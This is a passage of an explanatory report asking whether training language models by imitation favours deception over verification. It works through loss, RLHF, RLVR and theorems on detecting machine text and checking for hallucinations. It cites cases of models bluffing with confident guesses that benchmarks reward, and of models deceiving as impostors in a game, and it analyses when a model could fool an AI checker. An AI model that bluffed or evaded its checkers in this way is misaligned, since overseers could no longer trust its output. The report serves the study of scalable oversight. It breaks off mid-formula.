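# Does training on imitation favour deception over verification?

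## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in stages. In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce an enormous body of mostly human text, such as web pages, books, code and forum arguments. This training has an imitation objective, which means the model scores well when it gives high probability to the text, answers or actions of a reference source, usually people. Models trained this way plainly sound like people, but it is much less clear how the training affects their ability to tell true claims from false ones. That ability matters because developers now use language models to check the work of other language models.

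The worry is that imitation makes models better at passing for something they are not than at checking what is true. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Imitation rewards output that nobody can tell from human output.
2. Nothing in imitation rewards checking whether the output is true.
3. So a model's skill at passing grows faster than its skill at checking.
4. Later training does not reverse this.

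If all four hold, models that check other models start at a disadvantage, because the model being checked is better at looking right than the checking model is at noticing that something is wrong.

Researchers have published parts of this argument for years. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of test questions that invite popular misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training objective favours. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, states, "Mimicking text is a different goal than accurately modeling the world."

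### What next-token prediction rewards

A model handles text as tokens, chunks about the size of a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

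Suppose a sentence appears many times in the training text, and 90% of the writers finish it with a true word and 10% with a false one. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to the true ending and 0.1 to the false one has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. A model that assigns 0.99 to the true ending has a worse average loss of 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605, or about 0.47. A model that assigned the false ending zero probability would have infinite loss on any example that contained it.

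In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the training objective as the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from the training distribution p, where p̂ is the model. This loss is lowest when p̂ equals p, so training favours a model that matches the text, mistakes included. This stage produces a base model, which is an estimate of what people write.

### What happens after imitation

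Hardly anyone talks to a base model, though. Lambert (2025) explains why in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore begin the later stages with instruction tuning, which still trains the model by imitation, but on example requests paired with good answers. The loss is the same as before, except that only the answer counts towards it.

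In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike pure imitation, this trains the model away from some answers as well as towards others. But it rewards what raters like, and raters can like a false answer. Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective". Developers also usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which deliberately preserves much of what the model learned by imitation.

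Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares a final answer in mathematics with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and typically awards 1 or 0. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes training with a reward model as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgment against a program. If the program is sound, a wrong proof receives no reward even when it reads like the work of a good mathematician. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls RLVR the de facto method wherever a ground truth is available to check against, but none is available for most of what people ask about. In RLVR the program does the checking, and the model practises producing answers that pass. Experiments are needed to show whether that practice also makes the model better at checking.

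Modern training combines all of these, often over many rounds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training. According to the card, crowd workers also help improve the company's models, for example by choosing between outputs. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text in the corpus, along with preference data for reinforcement learning. An argument about imitation alone therefore applies only to an intermediate product. To extend it to the models people use, one must also assume that later training leaves the bias in place.

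### Who wrote it, and whether it is true

Human-likeness as a test for machines goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but saying that she is the real woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. A machine then takes the man's place, and with it the role of deceiver.

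Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes, and experimenters have since played versions of the game with modern language models. His discussion of arithmetic is more relevant here. He considers the objection that the interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums, which it would get right too reliably, and replies that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Impersonation means producing output that a judge takes for somebody else's, and succeeding at it can require giving wrong answers.

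That is one reason to distinguish origin detection from verification. Origin detection is deciding whether a person or a machine produced a text. Verification is deciding whether a statement, answer or proof is correct, whoever produced it.

A perfect imitator of a body of text in which 10% of the factual claims are false will state about 100 falsehoods in 1,000 claims, give or take ten or so. An origin detector, which judges whether a human or a machine wrote a text, cannot tell this output from the original. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) sets out the standard result that, when human and machine texts are equally common, the best possible detector has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. For a perfect imitator TV is zero, so the error rate is one half, which is no better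 than guessing. More computing power would not help, because the text contains no trace of its origin. But a checker with access to the facts can find all the false claims without knowing who wrote them.

Conversely, a program that multiplies twelve-digit numbers instantly and without error is easy to identify as a machine, yet a verifier will find nothing wrong with its answers. So evidence that people or programs cannot spot AI text is not, on its own, evidence that they cannot spot false text.

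By the definition in *AI Deception*, the perfect imitator was arguably deceiving people, since the survey defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. That definition is broader than is helpful. If deception means a statement or act aimed at giving another party a false belief, the 100 falsehoods are errors, because the imitator copied them along with everything else and aimed them at nobody. Deception in this narrower sense also doesn't require a falsehood. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a player who steers a discussion away from danger by bringing up other things that are true, each of which would pass a verifier that checks sentences in isolation.

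The 1,000-claims case depends heavily on the checker having "access to the facts". A checker that learned everything it knows from the same text may share the imitator's mistakes, and if it goes by how often people repeat a claim, it will approve popular myths. The worry about AI checking AI is most plausible for such a checker. But the problem is then what the checker knows, and better sources could fix it even if the imitator still imitated perfectly.

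### What would make the bias structural

Almost any model will be better at some tasks than others, so a gap between passing and checking could have ordinary causes. To be testable, the claim that "imitation structurally favours deception" must mean that the bias follows from the training objective itself and persists with more data, larger models and equal effort on deception and verification.

If a base model gets a multiplication wrong where its training text has the right answer, it has failed at its training objective, and more training should help. But a model that repeats a common myth about arthritis, in a context where people usually repeat it, has met that objective. More training of the same kind will only bring the rate at which it repeats the myth closer to the rate at which people do. *TruthfulQA* accordingly warned that scaling up would not by itself solve imitative falsehoods.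 This structural effect applies only to what the model writes. It leaves open whether the same model would recognise the myth as false if asked to check it.

Equal effort is the condition that experiments most easily break. If a developer spends months training a model to write, then turns it into a checker with a two-line instruction, and the writer wins, the result may reflect only the difference in effort. Success rates for the two skills also can't be compared directly. A model that fools judges 60% of the time and catches 60% of false claims is not equally good at both, because the first figure depends on the judges and the second on how hard the claims were. To show that one skill "grows faster" than the other, an experiment needs a common scale, or at least the same models in both roles against the same opponents.

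### What would count for and against each premise

In the limit, it is close to a mathematical fact that imitation rewards indistinguishable output, because only an exact match reaches the lowest log loss. Short of the limit, whether imitation rewards indistinguishable output is an empirical question. The premise gains support if the accuracy of the best origin detectors falls toward chance as models fit human text more closely, and loses support if models with very low loss still leave marks that a detector can use. Such marks may well remain, because log loss averages over all tokens and no judge takes part in the training.

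The claim that nothing in imitation rewards checking truth is the weakest of the four as stated. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe how next-token prediction could reward it. If false statements cluster in the same texts, a model that detects one can better predict the next. They trained small models on pairs of statements, either both correct or both filled in at random, and the models learned to separate true from false internally, which lowered their loss. They also found that 2.09% of event mentions in a corpus of news articles were labelled "certainly false", and that pairs from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. These labels concern whether an event took place, so they are only loose evidence about false claims in general. In the small models, "true" also meant little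 more than "frequent in the training data".

In this case, the loss rewards a model for telling true claims from false ones, but not for reporting the difference. For example, a model that recognises a moon-landing hoax story as false can use that knowledge to predict that the text will go on to claim the Earth is flat. The premise would regain support if further work showed that models track only popularity and style. Evidence that base models can tell true claims from widely believed false ones would refute it.

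Evidence that a model's ability to pass for human outgrows its ability to check statements would be a gap between the two that widens with scale when the same model does both. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues points the other way, with checking easier than producing. They turn a base model into a classifier by calling a statement valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, and they test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it classifies, apart from correction terms that are often small. However, the theorem compares checking with writing valid statements, and a model can pass for human while writing invalid ones. Random errors are also much easier to detect than errors designed to persuade.

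Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did find a gap between deception and detection. They had 18 models play 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to escape detection by their crewmates. Frontier reasoning models were much better than the other models at playing impostors, but about the same at catching them. All 18 models had learned from human text, but the frontier reasoning models had also been trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, so the gap may be real and imitation may have little to do with it.

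The same caution applies to whether later training reverses the bias. The reversal would be clear if a model improved more at checking than at passing after RLHF or RLVR. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training does reduce some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but they also explain why confident guessing survives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so developers who optimise for such scores end up rewarding bluffs. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question and penalising mistakes to match, for instance by deducting nine points for a wrong answer when the target is 90%. That would change the incentive to bluff without changing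 the imitation stage.

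## What mathematics says about telling imitation from the original

Training lowers a model's loss, but only down to a floor. People don't all write the same thing, so even a model that matches them exactly will sometimes give a low probability to the word that comes next. In the earlier case of a sentence that 90% of writers finish truthfully and 10% falsely, the floor was about 0.33, and the model that put 0.99 on the true ending had a loss of about 0.47. The difference, 0.14, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from those of its source and is zero only when the two match.

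If p is the probability distribution of the source and q is that of the model, KL is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over texts x drawn from p. The average loss on whole texts equals KL plus the entropy of the source, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing, so a developer can't calculate KL from the loss alone. But the entropy is the same for every model. As Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) point out in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, the difference between two models' losses therefore equals the difference between their KLs, so any reduction in loss reduces KL by the same amount.

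### From loss to the best possible detector

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, uses KL to bound the total variation distance: TV ≤ √(KL/2). The best possible detector's error rate is (1 − TV)/2, as above.

The two sentence endings show where that formula comes from. Suppose a judge knows both sets of probabilities and sees human and model endings equally often. The model gives the true ending more often than humans do (0.99 against 0.9), so the judge answers "machine" when it appears and is wrong in the 45% of all cases where a human wrote it. Humans give the false ending more often, so the judge answers "human" and is wrong in the 0.5% of all cases where the model wrote it. The total error is 45.5%, which matches the formula, since TV here is 0.09 and (1 − 0.09)/2 = 45.5%.

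Schnell derives the general formula the same way. For each possible text, the best judge picks the likelier source, so it errs only when the text came from the less likely one. Its error rate is therefore half the overlap between the two distributions. In the example, the judge also treats a false ending as evidence of a human author, and when it correctly identifies the model, it does so because the model was accurate.

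Suppose a model's KL divergence from human text is 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(0.02/2), or 0.1. The best detector then has an error rate of at least (1 − 0.1)/2, or 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit on AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Plot the first share against the second for every possible threshold, take the area under the highest curve this allows, and the result is

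AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, while guessing scores 0.5. With that TV, a teacher willing to accuse 1% of honest students would catch at most 11% of machine-written essays. Catching 90% at the same rate of false accusations would require a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues also construct cases that reach the limit exactly, so the formula can't be tightened in general.

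Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, follows the same chain from loss to KL divergence to total variation distance, and concludes that perfect detection becomes impossible as the two distributions converge. That argument is sound, but Ganie also proposes a trade-off between certainty about authorship and naturalness of text, modelled on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is an analogy, not a proof.

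It is much less clear that real models get close enough for the limit to matter. The KL of 0.02 is for a whole text, and KL adds up over tokens. To stay at 0.02 over a 500-token essay, a model's loss could exceed the floor by an average of only 0.00004 per token. If the excess were 0.02 per token, KL would reach 2 after 100 tokens. Pinsker's inequality would then show only that TV is at most 1, which is true of any two distributions.

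Sadasivan and colleagues tried to measure the trend. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the resulting sequences from web text with those from four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The estimated TV fell as the models grew, which supports the idea that better imitation lowers TV. But the estimates are a poor guide to the actual level of TV, because five groups hide most of the differences a detector could use.

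As Schnell notes, there is no single distribution of human writing. Training pulls a base model towards the mixture of all the writers in its training text. A teacher who knows how a particular student writes compares an essay with that student's writing, which is a much narrower source, and a perfect imitator of the whole web could be quite far from it. Developers then deliberately move the model away from the mixture with later training, such as RLHF.

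### When more text helps

With a TV of 0.1, a detector can do little better than chance on a single text, but someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can usually read hundreds of posts. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) based their reply to Sadasivan and colleagues on this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*.

Suppose a judge is right about each post 55% of the time, whoever wrote it, which is the best a symmetric judge can do at a TV of 0.1. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the judge can take a majority vote, which is right about 84% of the time with 100 posts and about 98% with 400. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of independent samples needed is of the order of 1/TV². Leaving constants aside, that is about 100 samples for a TV of 0.1 and about 10,000 for a TV of 0.01. Raising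 the required AUROC from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles the number.

The two results are compatible. KL adds up over independent texts, so 100 texts with a KL of 0.02 each have a total KL of 2, at which point Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the judge. Only a TV of exactly zero makes detection impossible no matter how much text the judge has.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea by giving a simple word-count classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, which raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so something else about the set-up probably helped too.

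The reply is weakest in assuming that the samples are independent. Sentences in one essay share a topic and an author, so the second sentence partly repeats the evidence in the first, and 100 copies of the same post give no more evidence than one. Sadasivan and colleagues raise this objection, and add that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays to judge one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, in which the number of samples needed rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups. The vote also assumes that all the samples come from a single source. If an account's owner writes some posts and has a model write the rest, collecting more posts won't settle whether the account is human or machine, because its posts come from both.

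So the 1/TV² rule is encouraging for people investigating accounts or publishers, and much less so for someone holding one short document.

### Turning a judge into a better model

Pinsker's inequality is useful only when the KL divergence is tiny. Another argument, which starts with the judge, connects low loss to indistinguishable text without requiring a tiny one.

Lower loss doesn't always make a model harder to detect. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues imagine a model of people's ages that has to spread its probability evenly from 0 to some maximum. The maximum with the lowest loss is 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower maximum gives that person's age zero probability and makes the loss infinite. But that model puts one person in six at 100 or older, which any judge would notice. A model that stopped at 90 would be far more convincing, even though its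 loss would be infinite.

This happens because the model is too rigid to use the difference the judge detects. A more flexible model could make centenarians rare without ruling them out, and its loss would fall. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that this works generally. Suppose a judge flags 30% of a model's texts but only 20% of real ones, an advantage of 0.1. We can make the model produce flagged texts less often by multiplying their probability by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. Because the judge flags fewer of the real texts, they gain probability on average, and the loss per text falls by about 0.009. In general, an advantage of *a* guarantees a fall of at least *a*²/2, which is 0.005 here.

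Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, built a theorem about training on this idea. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A judge reads the beginning of a real document and then the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. Its advantage, α, is how much more often it flags the model's tokens than the real ones.
2. Reweighting the model with this judge, in blocks of k tokens, lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k.
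3. The reweighted model is itself a neural network of the same kind. It is somewhat larger than the original, because it has to contain the judge and some working memory.
4. Now take a model with the lowest loss possible for its size, and suppose that no slightly larger network can lower the loss by more than ε²/4k. Then no judge within the size limit can have an advantage above ε, since building that judge into the model would have lowered the loss by more than that.
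5. The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so it can fall by that amount only a limited number of times. For most network sizes, therefore, the condition in step 4 holds.

Cao and Vempala show that a developer can find such a model with probability at least 0.9 by picking a starting size at random from a large enough range, then minimising the loss at that size and the next one up. Nobody has to find the judge or know what it looks for. KL can remain large throughout, as long as no modest enlargement of the network would reduce it much further.

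This result is the best mathematical support for the premise that imitation rewards indistinguishable output, because it covers judges with limited resources, which includes all real judges. But it concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind most current language models, and it assumes that training finds the true minimum of the loss, which real training doesn't guarantee.

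The guarantee also applies only if the model is larger than the judge by a factor of about k²/ε⁴, ignoring constants. For a window of k = 100 tokens and an advantage of ε = 0.1, that factor is 100 million. A smaller model might do just as well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. When developers use one language model to check another, the two are usually the same size, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to fool the judge.

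### Judges that test correctness

A judge in this theorem is any sufficiently small network that takes a stretch of text as input and outputs yes or no. It could check arithmetic equally well as look for odd phrasing. Cao and Vempala emphasize this, using training text made up of mathematical derivations that a small network can check.

If every derivation in the training text is correct, the checker never flags a real one. By the theorem, it can then flag the model's derivations only rarely, because frequent flags would give it an advantage in telling the two apart. So imitating correct, checkable text yields mostly correct text. A model that had learned only the look of a proof would fail this test, and its loss could still be lowered. This is a serious problem for the idea that imitation teaches only appearance.

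The guarantee, however, depends on the accuracy of the source. If 10% of the derivations in the training text were wrong, the checker would flag about 10% of the real ones, and it would do no better than chance at telling them from the derivations of a model that also got 10% wrong.

The checker's advantage is an average over every position in every document, so the guarantee is weak for rare kinds of text, even when they are easy to check. If derivations begin at only one position in 1,000, a model could get all of them wrong and give the checker an advantage of just 0.001. In that case the theorem guarantees nothing about derivations unless ε is well below 0.001, and the size of the model grows with 1/ε⁴.

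There is also a kind of text for which the checker has a decisive advantage. Cao and Vempala give the example of a prompt that asks for the prime factors of 49,990,139,543. A person can easily fill a document with correct statements of this sort by picking two large primes, multiplying them, and writing the product first. A language model is given the product and must find the primes, and cryptographers commonly assume that no efficient algorithm can do this for large enough numbers. Checking an answer is easy by comparison, since it only requires multiplying the proposed factors and testing whether they are prime.

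Under that assumption, Cao and Vempala show that for long enough numbers, the TV between the real text and the output of any efficient next-token model is at least 0.99. By the earlier formula, the best possible judge then errs at most 0.5% of the time, and here a short program can judge almost as well. Further training won't help the model, because the obstacle is how much computation the answer takes.

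This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the model's size and allows its running time to grow exponentially with k. The model that fools the checker may therefore find the factors by a search too long to carry out in practice. Cao and Vempala think such running times are probably unavoidable for some sources.

Factoring is therefore a counterexample to any claim that imitation always ends with the imitator ahead of the checker. Origin detection and verification also coincide here, because a wrong answer reveals that it came from the model. The example may not generalise beyond problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check, which include many puzzles and some kinds of proof. Anyone can make up a claim about what a minister said in 1974 in seconds, but checking it may take a day in an archive. None of these theorems guarantees the checker an advantage with claims of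 that kind.

### Fooling every feasible judge without matching the source

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that a model that has not learned its source can probably still produce output that no feasible judge can tell from the source.

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is the standard form of adversarial imitation. One network, the generator, produces samples, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real. Researchers had mostly assumed that if no discriminator of reasonable size could tell a generator's samples from real ones, the generator's distribution had to be close to the real one.

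The counterexample comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If it stretches 100 bits into 200, it can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, which is fewer than one in 10^30. A judge with unlimited time could list all the strings it can produce and spot its output almost every time, but if the generator is good, a judge with realistic resources can't.

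Chen and colleagues assume that good pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. From this they prove that, for a wide range of target distributions, there is a small, shallow generator network whose output no judge network of polynomial size (roughly, a size that grows at a manageable rate with the problem) can tell from the target. Yet the output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also built an example from a well-known candidate pseudorandom generator, and a judge they trained by standard methods failed to tell its output from truly random strings.

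The result depends on an unproven assumption because, as Chen and colleagues show, an unconditional proof that an explicit generator of this kind fools even fairly weak judges would settle long-standing open questions about the limits of computation. The result is also an existence proof about continuous data, so it doesn't show that training would lead to such a generator, let alone that a language model is one.

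Log loss is stricter than a GAN's objective in one respect. The generator in the 200-bit example gives zero probability to nearly every string in the target, so its log loss would be infinite. But a model trained on next-token prediction can also reach a low loss while its output differs from the original in an important way. Suppose the training text contains encrypted messages. An efficient model without the key achieves the lowest loss it can on those passages by predicting random characters. No feasible judge without the key can tell its output from the originals, although the originals carry messages and the imitations don't. A judge with the key could tell them apart immediately.

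Sadasivan and colleagues found the same gap between ideal and feasible judges. Critics objected that because language models choose their words with pseudorandom numbers, the true total variation distance from human text is always close to 1, so the AUROC limit places no real restriction on detectors. The researchers replied that no efficient detector can exploit this without knowing the random number generator's starting value, and they proved a nearly identical limit for efficient detectors.

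Whether a model passes every feasible test therefore depends on what those tests can detect as well as on the model. Adversarial training does not penalize a model for errors that no available judge can detect.

### Using an imitation model as a judge

A language model can be used to classify text as well as imitate it, because it assigns a probability to any text, including text it didn't write.

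If human and machine texts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a human wrote text x as p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p is the human distribution and q is the machine's. This is the optimal discriminator, and answering "human" whenever it exceeds one half gives the lowest possible error rate. Of the two sentence endings, the true one has a 48% chance of being human-written (0.9/1.89) and the false one has a 91% chance (0.1/0.11).

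Nobody has p itself, but a good imitation model is an estimate of p. So a developer who wants to detect an older model's output can use a better model in place of p and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to a text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that whenever one model has a lower loss than another, a simple function of the ratio of their probabilities separates the worse model's output from real text, with an advantage proportional to the difference in loss. The proof requires that the two models' probabilities never differ by more than some fixed factor, but this factor can be very large because it enters only through its logarithm.

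Better imitation therefore also improves origin detection, because every better imitator is a better judge of its predecessors' output. This counts against the premise that skill at passing as the original outgrows skill at checking, at least when the check is about who wrote a text. But a judge built only from the best available imitator can't detect that imitator's own output, because using the same model in both places in the formula gives exactly one half for every text.

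The formula also works for pairs of sources other than human and machine. With one model of correct proofs and another of flawed proofs, the same ratio would estimate the probability that a proof is correct, which is verification. But building the second model requires proofs labelled as flawed, and the data for ordinary imitation doesn't include such labels. The theory of learning what is valid from examples deals with how much the missing labels matter.

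### What this implies about truth

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources limits how much the probability of any event can differ between them, including the event that a text contains a false claim. If 10% of human texts contain one and TV is 0.1, then between 0% and 20% of the model's texts do. If TV is 0.01, the range is 9% to 11%. Close imitation therefore prevents a model from being either much less or much more truthful than its source, so it does not specifically favour falsehood. If a developer makes a model more accurate than the people it learned from, it will also become easier to tell apart from them.

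The same reasoning applies to checking. Suppose the source includes careful referees who find 80% of the errors in the papers they read. A perfect imitator, given a paper and the opening of a referee's report, would also find 80% of the errors, because a lower rate would distinguish it from the source. Perfect imitation therefore favours neither passing nor checking, since the model does both as well as the people it imitates. On some tasks, such as factoring, a real model may never imitate perfectly, however long it trains.

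Real models also fall short of the limit on ordinary text, and the theorems don't establish which ability a model acquires first. Log loss averages over all tokens, but a referee's verdict may depend on only a handful of them in a long report. A model could therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in loss by getting the report's style almost entirely right, while its verdicts remained poor. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens and whether larger models close the gap between style and verdicts.

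## What mathematics says about learning truth from examples

The theorems about imitation allow for errors in the source. Another branch of theory assumes the source is always right and examines how much a learner could get from it. The learner sees only true statements. Given enough of them, it can nearly always learn to produce new true statements, but it usually can't learn to tell whether everything a machine produces is true.

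This is the clearest mathematical support for the idea that learning from human text favours producing statements over checking them. Yet the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which also concerns models that learn only from true statements, shows that checking is easier than producing. Both results are correct, so the difference must come from their assumptions.

### Producing true statements

In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a game as a model of how children learn a grammar from hearing correct sentences. An adversary picks a target from a list of candidate sets of strings. The learner knows the list but not which set was picked. The adversary then shows the members of the target one at a time, in any order, as long as every member turns up eventually. After each example the learner guesses which set is the target, and nobody tells it whether the guess was right. The learner "identifies the target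 in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on, though it doesn't have to know when it has reached that point. In this report, the strings are statements and the target is the set of true ones.

Gold proved that for many quite simple lists of candidates, no learner can be sure of eventually settling on the correct one from true examples alone. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it, and few interesting ones do. The difficulty is overgeneralising, because a candidate that contains all the truths and some falsehoods fits every example the learner will ever see, whereas a candidate that omits a truth is ruled out when that truth eventually appears.

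In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept the same game but gave the learner an easier goal. After each example, the learner must produce a new string, and it succeeds if all its strings belong to the target from some point on. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite sets. A list is countable if its sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. The list of all sets that a computer program can generate is countable because the programs are countable.

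Suppose a learner is trying to name numbers from a set that is either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards or all of them except one, and it doesn't know which. It can always name a number larger than any it has seen or named before. It then never repeats a number, so it makes at most one mistake however long it runs, though it will never know whether it has made one.

Identifying the set is impossible. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, give the argument for a version that includes negative numbers. Take any method that supposedly works. The adversary defeats it like this:

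1. List the numbers in order, but skip 7. At some point the method has to guess "all but 7", because that would be the truth if the adversary went on skipping 7 for ever.
2. As soon as it does, show 7, and start skipping a number that hasn't appeared yet, such as 1,000.
3. When the method guesses "all but 1,000", show 1,000 and start skipping a later number.

If this goes on forever, every number appears, so the correct answer is that none is missing. But the method has given a different answer infinitely many times.

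Charikar and colleagues also show that a learner allowed two guesses at a time would succeed. One guess is always "all the numbers", and the other is "all but the smallest number not seen so far". From some point on, one of the two is always right. But the learner still can't determine which, so it can't determine whether a number is missing.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm produces valid strings without having to identify the target. It keeps a chain of candidate sets that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before. Eventually the target joins the chain for good, and every set after it is a subset of it. The algorithm picks its string from the last set in the chain, so from then on the string is valid even though the target's position is unknown.

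The drawback is that the last set may be only a tiny part of the target. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English.

### Checking a machine's output

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, put a checker into the same game. The adversary picks a target and a second set, G, which contains everything some machine can output. The checker sees true statements one at a time and can ask whether any particular string is in G. From some point on, it must answer correctly whether everything in G is true. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a checker can do this if and only if a learner can identify the target, so for most lists it can't.

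A machine that may name any whole number is free of error only if every whole number is correct. The adversary can defeat any checker of this machine with the same trick as before, leaving one number out of the examples until the checker reports an error and then showing that number.

The general proof shows that a working checker is possible exactly when the target can be identified. If a checker can identify the target, it can compare the machine's outputs with the target one by one. Conversely, someone with a working checker can identify the target by treating each candidate set as if it were a machine's output. The examples rule out every candidate that lacks a true statement, and the checker rules out every candidate that contains a false one. From some point on, the first remaining candidate is the target.

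Negative examples, which are items explicitly labelled as wrong, reverse the result. Karbasi and colleagues let the adversary go through every possible string, true or false, and label each one correctly. Checking then becomes possible for every countable list. In the number game, the checker can report no error until it sees a label such as "7 is not in the set", and report an error from then on. If no number is missing, no such label arrives, and the checker is right throughout.

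The method for the general case is just as simple. It reports an error if the machine can output any string that has been labelled "false" so far. This checker therefore catches a mistake only after somebody has labelled that statement. It doesn't generalise from one false statement to another, and the theorem relies on labels for every string, so detection is "possible" only in a weak sense. False labels still provide information that true examples alone don't, because a statement's absence from the examples so far doesn't make it false.

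Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for RLHF. That is only partly convincing, because a rater who prefers one answer isn't labelling the other as false. RLVR comes closer to meeting the theorem's requirements on tasks where a program can mark answers as wrong.

The impossibility result also depends on judging a whole machine rather than a single statement. A checker of one statement can work without negative examples by calling the statement false until it appears among the examples. If the statement is true, it will eventually appear, and if it is false, the checker was right from the start. The same rule works for any finite list of statements. It would be useless in practice, because it rejects every true statement that has not yet appeared, but it shows that the difficulty lies in confirming that infinitely many statements are all true.

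### Having to cover everything

The generator in these theorems can choose which true strings to produce, while the checker has to judge whatever the machine produces. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) removes that choice by requiring the generator to be able to produce every true string it hasn't seen, and no false ones. For any model that writes one token at a time, this is as hard as identification, which puts the generator in the same position as the checker. Negative examples also help it as they help the checker, by making full coverage without errors possible for every countable list.

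How much of the target a cautious generator must leave out depends on the list. In the number game, a model that can name every number except the smallest it hasn't seen will eventually make no mistakes, and at any moment it leaves out at most one valid number. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that, for any countable list, an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of the target in the long run. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may name the other half first.

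Real language models can't freely choose what to write about, because users ask them questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a version of their theorem in which the adversary supplies a prompt at each step, but any continuation that makes the whole string valid counts as a success, even one that changes the subject. Having to give the actual answer is a harder task, and closer to the one Kalai and colleagues studied.

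### Birthdays, where producing is harder

Written out in full, the bound that Kalai and colleagues prove for a base model acting as its own checker is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid strings and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of strings in each.
- err is the probability that a string the model writes is an error.
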